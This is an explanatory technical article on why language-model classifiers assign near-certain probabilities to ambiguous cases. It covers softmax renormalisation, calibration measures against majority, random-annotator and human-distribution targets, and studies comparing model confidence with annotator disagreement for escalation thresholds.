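# Near-certain probabilities from language models on ambiguous cases

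## What the probability is and when a case is ambiguous

Many organisations use large language models to sort text, such as support messages by topic, online posts by whether they break a rule, and hospital notes by type of injury. The model reads the text with a list of allowed labels and returns one of them. Many of these systems attach a number between 0 and 1 to the label, which their operators use to decide which cases to leave to the software and which to send to a person. Passing a case to a person or a stronger model is called escalation. It works only if the number drops for cases that need a person, but the number often stays close to 1 for those cases too.

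In an invented example, a customer writes to a software company: "I cancelled last month and you charged me again." The company's classifier has two labels, Billing and Cancellation, and it returns Billing with a probability of 99.8%. Some experienced agents would also pick Billing, because the company owes the customer a refund. Others would pick Cancellation, because the cancellation evidently failed and the customer will be charged again next month.

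The message and the figure are made up, but figures like it are common. In *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?*, Circo (2026) had gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read 500 emergency room notes and name the injured body part. The model gave its chosen label a probability above 0.9 for 434 notes. For those notes, the probability averaged 0.99 and 92% of the labels were right.

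### From raw scores to 99.8%

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model's last layer gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) describes this step for safety labels.

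For classification, only the tokens that stand for labels matter. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, a benchmark of some 92,000 questions, give the usual recipe for models whose weights are public. The prompt ends exactly where the answer should begin. The program reads the scores of the label tokens ("A" and "B", or "yes" and "no") at that position and applies softmax to those alone. The result is the token probability. With a raw score *a* for Billing and *b* for Cancellation, it is

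p(Billing) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. A probability of 99.8% means odds of 0.998 to 0.002, or 499 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 499 is about 6.2. So the classifier's 99.8% means that the raw score for Billing is about 6.2 higher than the raw score for Cancellation. A gap of 2.2 would have given 90%, and a gap of 4.6 would have given 99%. The formula doesn't include how agents would vote or how often messages like this one turn out to be about billing, so testing is needed to find out whether the probability matches either.

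Restricting the softmax to the allowed labels, known as renormalisation, also discards information about how much probability the model gave to other words. Suppose the model gives 49.9% to Billing, 0.1% to Cancellation, and the other 50% to words such as "Refund", "Both" and "Unclear". After renormalisation, Billing has 99.8%. It would also have 99.8% if the model had given 4.99% to Billing, 0.01% to Cancellation, and the other 95% to words that are not labels.

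Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, call this renormalisation bias and blame it for much of the overconfidence of such classifiers. In their example, a model would describe a text as "thrilling", but the only labels available are Joy and Sadness. The mechanism is real, but it is less clear how much of the overconfidence it explains. They write that ordinary renormalisation pushes the probabilities for comments of disputed toxicity above 0.90, but only 10 of the 20 comments in their appendix score that high, and one scores 0.053.

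A probability of exactly 1.0 may mean only that the opposite label was missing from a shortened list of tokens. Commercial interfaces often return only the most likely tokens, and *MoVa* (2025), a method for classifying texts by the moral values in them, uses the top 20. If the opposite label is on that list, the program rescales the two labels' probabilities to add up to 1. If it is missing, the program assigns the chosen label a probability of 1.0.

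In the support example the two probabilities must add up to 1, and so no share is left for "a person should decide". The nearest thing the classifier can return is a split close to 50–50, and that could equally mean that both labels fit, that neither does, or that the message is unreadable. Imagine a third label, "Send to a person", with the same raw score as Billing. The probability of Billing would fall from 499/500 to 499/999, just under one half. The original 99.8% is fully compatible with that. (In practice a new label changes the prompt and shifts all the scores, so only a trial can show what a particular model would do.)

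### Stated confidence and sampled agreement

The number beside a label may be a token probability or a stated confidence, which the model writes out as text when an operator asks for it, for instance "Confidence: 95". The method in *ConfTuner* (2025) makes clear that the model produces this figure like any other token, by a softmax over candidates such as "95", "90" and "80". Stated confidence answers a separate question from the label, and it need not match the label's token probability. For example, a model can give Billing a token probability of 99.8% and then write "85".

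Probabilities a model writes out and those read from its token scores are easy to confuse in published results because both are presented as lists of probabilities. Chen and colleagues had closed commercial models write a value for each option and divided each value by the sum, but for open models they read the token scores. Decision models, a recent type of model, return probabilities over preset answers directly and write no text. The best known is Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI.

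Sampled agreement is the share of answers that give the most common label when a model is asked the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, drew ten answers per text, so agreement could only be a multiple of 10%. The smallest sample that could give 99.8% is 500 answers, 499 of them with the same label.

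The temperature, which controls randomness, also affects how often answers vary. Cook and Song used a temperature of 0.5, which means dividing all raw scores by 0.5 before the softmax. That doubles the gap of 6.2 in the support example. If the label is the first thing the model writes, Cancellation would then appear about once in 249,000 answers, compared with once in 500 at a temperature of 1, so ten identical answers are weak evidence that a case is clear.

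### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard condition that, among all cases where the model's highest probability is p, the share of right answers is also p. For example, about 80% of answers with a probability of 0.8 should be right. A model is overconfident if the average probability it gives its answers is higher than the share of them that are right. Which answer counts as right when people disagree is a separate question.

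The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts cases into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

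Ten invented cases show how much the two measures can differ. The model labels seven correctly and three incorrectly, and the same labels come with two different scores.

| Case | Label | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.999 | 0.70 |
| 2 | right | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| 3 | right | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| 4 | right | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| 5 | right | 0.990 | 0.70 |
| 6 | right | 0.990 | 0.70 |
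| 7 | wrong | 0.980 | 0.70 |
| 8 | right | 0.970 | 0.70 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.950 | 0.70 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.930 | 0.70 |

With bins 0.1 wide, all of Score A's values fall into the top bin. Their average is 0.98 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.28, which is very bad. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in all but one of them (case 8 against case 7), so the AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95. Score B is 0.70 for every answer, which matches the accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of exactly 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so it doesn't help in choosing which cases to check.

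A real model has produced scores like Score B. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, asked four language models to sort IT support tickets into eight categories and state their confidence. GPT-4o-mini, given three sample tickets per category, stated a confidence of 1.000 on all 1,000 test tickets and got 45.9% of them right. Gupta then fitted a correction on separate tickets, which changed every 1.000 to 0.480. The ECE fell from 0.541 to 0.021, but the AUROC stayed at 0.500 because this sort of correction can't separate tickets that all have the same score.

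The trade-off also appears, in milder form, in Cook and Song's averages, where token probabilities rank better but confidence stated on a five-step verbal scale is better calibrated.

The system escalates a case when its confidence falls below a set threshold. That threshold determines both the number of errors and the coverage, which is the share of cases the system decides without escalation. An operator who takes Score A at face value and sets the threshold at 0.90 gets 100% coverage and three errors. An operator who has looked at past results and sets it at 0.985 gets 60% coverage and no errors. With Score B, any threshold gives either 100% coverage or 0%.

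Scores with few distinct values have a milder version of the same defect. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports a system that could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of its predictions, but had to reject 39.7% to reach 98% because no threshold was available in between.

### Three reasons to escalate

An ambiguous case is an input that informed people would label differently even when given the same instructions. The human label distribution is the share of people who would choose each label. If 55 of 100 trained agents would file the cancellation message under Billing and the rest under Cancellation, the distribution is 55% Billing and 45% Cancellation.

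The words "informed" and "same instructions" matter here, because an annotator who misreads the message also produces disagreement. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists telling such errors apart from real differences of judgement as one of the field's challenges. If ten labels split nine to one, the one could be an error or a real difference of judgement. Baan and colleagues ran their tests on ChaosNLI, a data set with 100 labels per case. Its makers also enforced strict guidelines so that nobody could easily dismiss the disagreement as noise.

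This kind of ambiguity is aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that it lies in the input itself. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) gives the example "Where is the bank?", which could be about a financial institution or the edge of a river. Even perfect information about both would not let a model determine which one the speaker meant.

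Epistemic uncertainty comes from information the model lacks. Suppose a customer complains that "Harbour", an add-on the company launched last week, is still running. Every agent at the company would choose the same label, but the model has no information about the name. Supplying that information would remove the doubt, whereas resolving the doubt about the cancellation message requires asking the customer or writing a clearer rule about which team handles failed cancellations.

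High stakes are a reason to escalate even when nobody doubts the label. If the customer adds that the charge bounced a rent payment and that a lawyer is involved, the company may want a person to handle the case at any level of confidence. The threshold for automation should therefore reflect the stakes, as it does in Gupta's cost model, which assigns a cost of 0 to a correct automatic decision, 1 to a human review and 5 to a wrong decision. Automation is then justified when 5 × (1 − p) is at most 1, which means p must be at least 0.80. Similarly, if a probability of 99.8% is accurate, it justifies automation unless an error costs more than 500 times as much as a human review. Very few support messages have stakes that high, so if the company takes the number at face value, it will process the cancellation message automatically.

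A single probability does not show whether doubt comes from the input or from the model. Cook and Song argue that doubt in classification, unlike in question answering, mostly reflects the difficulty of assigning a label rather than missing knowledge. That seems right for tasks such as judging sentiment, but doubtful for categories an organisation has invented. In Gupta's test, the best language model got 47.7% of the tickets right, while DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, got 87.9% of the same ones right. The language models were given category names like "Internal Project" and at most three examples of each category, but no definitions. Much of the tickets' apparent difficulty came from knowledge missing from the prompt.

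### An "escalate" label and an escalation threshold

A system can send cases to a person in two ways, and they fail differently. One is to compare the model's score with a threshold set outside the model. The operator can move the threshold at any time without changing the model, but it catches only cases with low scores. Catching the cancellation message would require a threshold above 0.998, which would probably catch a great many routine messages too.

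The alternative is to add "Send to a person" to the list of labels. The new label has its own raw score, so the model can choose it no matter how far apart the scores for Billing and Cancellation are. But the operator has much less control over how often the model chooses it.

Most of the evidence on labels of this type comes from a similar label, "none of these". In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested nine decision models on 762 synthetic customer requests, 144 of which matched none of the available categories. Eight of the nine recognised only 6% to 27% of those 144. Jev was right on 92.1% of the requests that had a category and 21.5% of those that had none. It made 14 errors at a probability of 0.9 or more, and in 12 of them it gave a category to a request that had none. The ninth model, Google's Gemini-Decision-1,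 recognised 86.8%, so the problem is not inherent to decision models.

Language models can also err in the other direction. In seven of Gupta's eight set-ups, the most common misclassification put tickets in the catch-all category "Miscellaneous". Under one prompt, Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, put 77.5% of the tickets there.

"None of these" is a different label from "escalate". The cancellation message fits two categories, so a model that used "none of these" correctly would not choose it for that message.

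Some systems combine the label and the threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for moderating online content, in which the model answers with one of four digits, for "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". A second, much simpler model uses the token probabilities, the stated confidence and any "inconclusive" label to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The system applies a threshold to that estimate to decide whether a person sees the case. The paper calls the "inconclusive definition" cases epistemic, meaning that they come from gaps in the moderation policy. The word doesn't fit in its usual sense, because two well-informed reviewers using the same incomplete policy could also disagree about such a post.

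## Theory: what probability an ambiguous case deserves

A calibrated probability matches the share of answers that are right. When informed people disagree about a case, that share depends on whose label counts as right. Researchers use three targets: the majority label, the label of one annotator drawn at random, and the whole human label distribution.

### The same 0.998 against three targets

Suppose a company's agents split 60 to 40 over how to label each of 100 support messages. For every message, a classifier picks the majority's label and gives it a probability of 0.998.

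If the majority label counts as right, the classifier gets all 100 messages right. Its probability is 0.002 below its accuracy, so it is almost perfectly calibrated.

If one randomly drawn agent decides each message, the classifier's label is right for about 60 of them, and the gap is 0.398. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) define this target formally in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. Among all cases where the model gives its chosen label a probability of p, a randomly drawn annotator should agree with that label a fraction p of the time.

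The difference is larger under log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. Scored against a random agent's label, the classifier has a loss of 0.002 on 60% of the messages and 6.21 (−ln 0.002) on the other 40%, for an average of about 2.49. A model that stated 0.6 would average 0.67, the lowest possible. In general, if a share q of annotators choose a label and the model gives it probability p, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. Scored against the majority label, 0.998 does better than 0.6, with a loss of 0.002 per message compared with 0.51.

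With two labels, matching a random annotator on one case is the same as matching the human label distribution. Across many cases the two can differ, because calibration is an average. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 50 messages and split 60 to 40 on another 50. A classifier that assigns 0.8 to the majority label on every message is calibrated against a random annotator, who would agree with 80% of its labels. But it is off by 0.2 on each message, and no threshold could separate the clear messages from the contested ones. Matching the distribution would require probabilities of 1 for the first 50 and 0.6 for the rest.

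The majority target is no better for finding contested cases. The ideal probability for the majority label is 1 whether the agents are unanimous or split 60 to 40, so a classifier that matched the target perfectly would not show which messages divide people. The target is also unstable near an even split. If two of 100 agents switch and a 51–49 majority for Billing becomes 49–51, the ideal probability for Billing drops from 1 to 0.

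The gap is also 0.002 only if the panel is large enough for its majority to match the workforce's. If the workforce splits 60 to 40 and a company asks only five agents, the less popular label wins 32% of the time, and the classifier's gap grows to about 0.315. With one label per case, the gap is 0.398 again, because that label comes from a random annotator. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, note that most language data sets record a single annotation per case. A benchmark with such labels therefore measures calibration against a random annotator, even if its makers treat the labels as the truth.

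Small panels also limit the distribution target. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studies how severe annotators judge cyberbullying comments to be, using five labels per comment. It points out that even a model that predicted exactly how the whole pool of annotators would split could not match five sampled labels exactly.

### The case against calibrating to the majority

Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that any classifier that outputs the exact human label distribution should count as perfectly calibrated. The usual ECE, computed against majority labels, does not meet this requirement. Such a classifier, which they call an oracle, always predicts the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence equals the majority's share, which is below 1 wherever people disagree. On the 60–40 messages, the oracle would have an ECE of 0.40, and the classifier that outputs 0.998 would have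 an ECE of 0.002. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes the same point with three labels. If people split 62/25/13, a model that correctly assigns 0.62 to the majority label counts as underconfident.

They tested this on ChaosNLI, in which each case is a pair of sentences. Annotators judge whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. In one case, where one sentence describes an elderly woman making a design on a loom and the other describes her as sewing, the 100 annotators split 35/31/34. ChaosNLI contains far more disagreement than usual: according to *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which introduced it, two of its three parts consist of cases on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed.

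The oracle, which reported the shares of the 100 votes, had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14. The oracle therefore looked worse than RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa picked the majority label for only 74% of cases. Since the oracle's accuracy is 1, its ECE of 0.25 means that the majority label received 75% of the votes on average.

Baan and colleagues propose three replacement measures. One is the human entropy calibration error (EntCE), which is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the human label distribution. Entropy measures spread, and is 0 when one label has all the probability and 0.69 for an even split between two. For the classifier that gives 0.998, the error is 0.01 − 0.67 = −0.66, which is negative because the model is more certain than people are. A model that gave 0.6 to the wrong label would have an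 error of 0, because entropy doesn't depend on which label has which probability.

The human ranking calibration score (RankCS) is the share of cases where the model ranks the labels in the same order as people do. The 0.998 classifier scores 1 because it always ranks the popular label first. The human distribution calibration error (DistCE) is the strictest of the three. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's distribution and the human one, which for a 60–40 message is (0.398 + 0.398) / 2 = 0.398. It needs no bins and gives an error for each case, but it requires several annotations per case.

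A correction can also look better on one measure than on another. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one fitted number, which makes its probabilities less extreme if the number is above 1. Dividing RoBERTa's scores by 2 cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, with fewer very large errors and fewer near-perfect matches. Its average EntCE rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so it went from being more certain than people to less certain. Baan and colleagues had even chosen the temperature using the test cases themselves, the most favourable way to choose it.

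Improving a model's calibration to the majority label can worsen its calibration to individual annotators' labels. Tao and colleagues generated artificial data with two clear groups of cases and a third group in which annotators split 70 to 30, then trained a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling, also fitted to the majority labels, reduced the expected calibration error against the majority label from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against a random annotator's label from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, so the scaling made the probabilities more extreme.

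Fitting the temperature to majority labels provably biases it downwards on a group of contested cases where the model already gives the majority label more than its share of the votes. On such a group, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss against the majority labels, while reducing the loss against the annotators' votes requires raising it. On the 60–40 messages, fitting to the majority would push the temperature towards zero and the probability of the majority label towards 1. Fitting to the agents' votes would require shrinking the gap between the raw scores from 6.2 to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which takes a temperature of about 15.

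Tao and colleagues still measure ECE against randomly drawn labels because a user typically sees one label per case. This is reasonable for estimating how often a user will disagree with the system, but the classifier that assigns 0.8 to everything would get a perfect ECE. Tao and colleagues also compute scores against the full distribution, which would reveal that classifier's flaw.

### When disagreement is error

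The argument for matching the human label distribution depends on the minority's labels being valid, but some of them are mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 ChaosNLI cases and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

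Counting each label once per case, the annotators gave 878 labels, of which 749 were judged valid, so about 15% were errors. Cases still had an average of 1.5 valid labels. The 15% may be an overestimate, because the annotators read each other's explanations before judging their own, and some may have rejected a label that was defensible.

Annotators also disagree in data sets where people choose the better of two AI answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such data sets, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to annotation error.

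Errors on this scale change the right probability but don't bring it close to 0.998. If a quarter of the 40 minority votes are errors and all 60 majority votes are correct, the majority's corrected share is 60/90, or 0.67. A probability of 0.998 would be justified only if 99.7% of the minority votes were errors.

Other disagreements come from vague instructions. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) traces part of the disagreement in ChaosNLI to annotators' different assumptions about whether both sentences refer to the same thing. A clearer rule could settle many such cases, though not necessarily in the majority's favour. If the support company decides that every failed cancellation belongs under Cancellation, nearly all trained agents will file the message there, and a probability of 99.8% for Billing will be wrong under all three targets.

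For some tasks, an expert can settle the cases on which annotators do not agree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about cancer patients' records, and a senior haematologist ruled wherever they did not agree. The haematologist could adopt either answer or give a different one. The model's probability should then refer to the expert's ruling, which the majority label only estimates. A probability of 0.998 may be justified for a question on which ordinary annotators split 60 to 40, if the expert agrees with the model's answer in 998 of 1,000 such cases. The researchers excluded questions on which the haematologist also abstained, so some remained unsettled.

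The organisation that runs a task partly decides whether it has one right answer. Annotation can be prescriptive, with everyone applying one consistent view, or descriptive, recording what different people believe, a distinction that Baan and colleagues drew on in 2024. The question is also partly empirical, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether annotators behave as if they shared one truth or differed in structured ways.

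The second possibility matters because a 60–40 split can come from two unanimous groups. If the billing team always chooses Billing and the retention team always chooses Cancellation, the 60% reflects only the teams' relative sizes. The probability that a given agent will agree is 1 or 0, depending on the agent's team.

### What a model's own uncertainty can reveal

Collecting many labels per case is expensive, so operators would like to judge from the model's output alone how far its probabilities are from the right ones. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that this is impossible in general if the amount of ambiguity is unknown. They treat question answering as classification by grouping answers with the same meaning. They assume that every question has a true distribution over answers, *t*, and that the model could in principle learn it. The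 model's own distribution is *p*. The expected log loss then splits into two parts:

CE(t, p) = H(t) + KL(t ‖ p)

The entropy H(t) is the aleatoric uncertainty, which no model can remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from stating *p* instead of *t*, and is defined as the epistemic uncertainty. For a 60–40 message and a stated probability of 0.998, the expected loss is 2.487, of which 0.673 is entropy and 1.814 is divergence.

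If every question has exactly one right answer, H(t) is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model gave that answer. Two theorems link this uncertainty to the entropy of *p*. When *p* is spread out, epistemic uncertainty must be high. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.6, the right answer doesn't either, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

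If a model's average loss is low and *p* is concentrated, epistemic uncertainty is probably low. When the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.998, its loss on that question is at least 6.2. A model with an average loss of 0.1 can therefore make such mistakes on at most 1.6% of questions (0.1/6.2). If it is this confident on 80% of questions, at least 98% of its confident answers must be right.

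This reasoning fails once questions can have several valid answers. For any prediction *p*, the epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution equals *p*, but at least the logarithm of the number of answers if the true distribution puts all its probability on the answer with the lowest probability under *p*. Any score computed from *p* alone is the same in both cases. For example, a classifier that assigns 99.8% to Billing could be exactly right, if 99.8% of agents would choose Billing, or as wrong as possible, if all of them would choose Cancellation.

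Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. The standard ensemble score, mutual information, is high when the models are individually confident but disagree. If one model is certain of Billing and another of Cancellation, the score is at its maximum. But the average of their predictions is 50–50, which is exactly right if the agents also split 50–50.

The impossibility result applies only to what a prediction reveals about one case when nothing else is known. Tomov and colleagues show that the problem disappears if, for example, the true distribution is known to be uniform. The result doesn't rule out help from annotated past cases or from a separate method of detecting ambiguity.

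Validating a model on majority labels can hide its epistemic uncertainty. On the 60–40 messages, the classifier's average loss against the majority label is 0.002. With that loss, the guarantee for confident answers would certify more than 99.9% of the classifier's answers, although every one of them has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.81.

To get questions with known answer distributions, Tomov and colleagues took two existing sets of questions with several valid answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often English Wikipedia states each answer. For one question about the princesses in the film *Frozen*, they found Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They obtained 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA this way. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, whose questions have one right answer.

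The study tested six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (three base models and their instruction-tuned versions) and measured how well each score ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, a ranking no better than guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Semantic entropy is the spread of 30 sampled answers after grouping them by meaning, and a probe is a small network trained on the model's internal activations.

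| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

The scores got worse as the true answers became more evenly spread, and many of them ranked the cases backwards for the most ambiguous questions. Larger models did not help. Across four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the performance of semantic entropy rose with model size from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. The instruction-tuned models gave a single answer to most questions no matter how many answers were valid, so there was almost no spread to measure.

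The weak point of the experiments is the meaning of "true distribution". A model that always names Elsa has answered correctly, but by this standard it has high epistemic uncertainty because it doesn't name Anna a third of the time. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, so the counting is fairly robust, but this doesn't show that a good model should reproduce them. The objection has less force for classification, where an operator may want to know the distribution of agents' votes. The probe results are empirical, since the proofs don't cover internal activations.

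*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also found that mutual information performs very poorly, especially on AmbigQA. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous question and repeat it, so both token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers suggest certainty. For some models, stated confidence reflected the ambiguity better.

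Ensembles remain useful where answers are either right or wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones, even among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the paper tested whether answers were correct, not whether probabilities matched a distribution of valid answers.

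### What "overconfident" means

The classifier that states 0.998 is therefore overconfident by 0.398 if the target is a random agent's label or the human label distribution, but not if the target is the majority label. If an expert decides the correct label, nobody can tell whether the classifier is overconfident until the expert has ruled on a good number of the messages.

Part of the confusion comes from reading one number in two ways, as the probability that a model's answer is wrong or as the share of people who would choose each label. Baan and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two and argue that a single distribution cannot represent both. The complaint about "Harbour", the add-on unknown to the model, illustrates the problem. All agents would choose the same label, so the human label distribution is 100 to 0, but a model that has to guess should not assign a probability of 1. If it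 gives 0.5, the operator cannot tell the model's lack of knowledge from a real split among the agents. Baan and colleagues would use the model's probabilities for the human label distribution and train a separate component to predict the model's errors.

The human label distribution is the appropriate target for an operator who wants to find ambiguous cases, because it is the only one of the three targets whose ideal value varies with how much labelers disagree. If 55 of 100 trained agents would file the cancellation message under Billing, the model should give Billing a probability of 0.55. That is below the 0.80 threshold in Gupta's cost model, so a person would review the message. Under the majority standard, the probability should be 1, and the software would process the message without review.

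## Experiments that compare model confidence with human disagreement

The simplest way to test whether a model's confidence follows human disagreement is to compare its average confidence on cases where annotators agreed with its average confidence on cases where they split.

### Confidence on unanimous and split decisions

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used this design on high-school maths assessments from Khan Academy, an online education organisation. In these assessments, a chatbot asks a student to explain an answer, and a scorer decides whether the student's replies meet a given criterion. Three expert annotators each made the same 2,100 decisions. They were unanimous on 1,887 and split two to one on the other 213. Three small language models then made the same decisions and gave a probability, from 0 to 100, that each decision was correct.

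| Model | Stated confidence, unanimous | Stated confidence, split | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.53 |

All three models stated lower confidence on the split decisions and on decisions that took the annotators longer. The rank correlations between confidence and annotator time were −0.43 for Claude Haiku, −0.27 for GPT nano and −0.18 for Gemini Lite. So stated confidence carries some information about what people find hard, but Burleigh cautions that the cause may be superficial. For example, long conversations could both lower a model's confidence and slow the annotators down.

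Accuracy fell much further than confidence when annotators disagreed. The calibration errors Burleigh reports imply that Gemini Lite agreed with the majority on about 93% of unanimous decisions and 61% of split ones, while its stated confidence fell by only 1.4 percentage points. Claude Haiku agreed with the majority on about 62% of split decisions, with a stated confidence of 83%. Since one annotator in three rejected the majority label on these decisions, a randomly drawn annotator would have agreed with either model only about 54% of the time.

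Three votes are a crude measure of ambiguity. If 60% of all experts would choose one label and 40% the other, three experts chosen at random will be unanimous 28% of the time. If 95% would choose the same label, three will split 14% of the time. The unanimous and split groups each contain some cases that belong in the other, which probably makes the measured drop in confidence smaller than the true one. Burleigh also included only criteria on which the annotators agreed well overall, so the results may not hold for vaguer criteria.

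### Why a significant difference can be useless for a threshold

All the differences in the table have p-values below 0.001, but this only shows that the averages differ by more than chance would explain. With 2,100 decisions, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations is enough to pass the usual 5% test. An escalation threshold has to separate individual cases, which requires the two groups to overlap very little.

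Claude Haiku had the largest difference in average confidence between unanimous and split decisions, 1.16 standard deviations. For a rough estimate, suppose its confidence followed a bell curve of equal width in each group. Escalating every decision below the average confidence for split decisions would catch half of the split decisions, about 107. It would also escalate 12% of the unanimous decisions, which are almost nine times as numerous, adding about 232. Fewer than a third of the escalated decisions would then be ones on which the experts split. Catching 90% of the split decisions would mean escalating about 58% of all decisions, or about 74% with GPT nano's difference of 0.69.

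Gemini Lite used only three confidence values in 2,100 decisions, so an operator has very few thresholds to choose from. A threshold of 0.80, the break-even point in Gupta's cost model, would be of little use for a model whose average confidence on contested decisions is 0.98.

Burleigh simulated a system that passes low-confidence decisions to a larger model from the same company, and measured agreement with the majority label by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With Claude Haiku and a threshold of 0.77, the system escalated 7% of decisions and reached a kappa of 0.802. Using the larger model for every decision gave 0.819, but the system cost 76% less. With GPT nano, the system had to escalate 47% of decisions to get close to the larger model's kappa. With Gemini Lite, it escalated 13% at the highest threshold tested, 0.99, and still fell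 short of the larger model's kappa.

Claude Haiku's success mostly reflects the 90% of decisions on which the experts were unanimous, where its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.876. On the split decisions, the AUROC was 0.620 for Claude Haiku, 0.595 for GPT nano and 0.512 for Gemini Lite, so stated confidence hardly indicates whether a model has sided with the majority. Escalating to a stronger model also has limits, since the larger models' kappa on the escalated decisions was only between 0.47 and 0.67.

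In a much smaller test, accuracy also dropped on cases people were unsure about. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, needed a classifier to judge whether a model's written reasoning cited a particular factor, such as an applicant's religion, as a reason for its decision. Two authors labelled 100 examples and marked each verdict as "clearly" or "maybe". They were confident about 79 examples and uncertain about 21.

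| Model | Errors on 79 clear cases | Errors on 21 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.1% | 33.3% |

With 21 cases, a single error moves the rate by almost five percentage points. The 95% interval is about 28% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 11% to 45% for GPT-4.1-mini, so the table isn't enough to rank the models on uncertain cases. The gap between the two columns is more convincing because all five models show it. Arcuschin and colleagues didn't record the models' confidence, so the test shows only how far confidence would have to fall to remain accurate. GPT-5.2, for example, would need an average confidence of about 0.96 on the clear cases and 0.71 on the uncertain ones.

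### Predicting how people's votes divide

A stricter test compares the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes. For a case with two labels, *p* is the share of annotators who would choose the first label, and the variance *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much they disagree. It is 0 when they are unanimous, 0.24 for a 60–40 split and 0.25 for an even split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) scores models on how well their predicted variance correlates with the human variance and on the distance between the model's and the annotators' label distributions.

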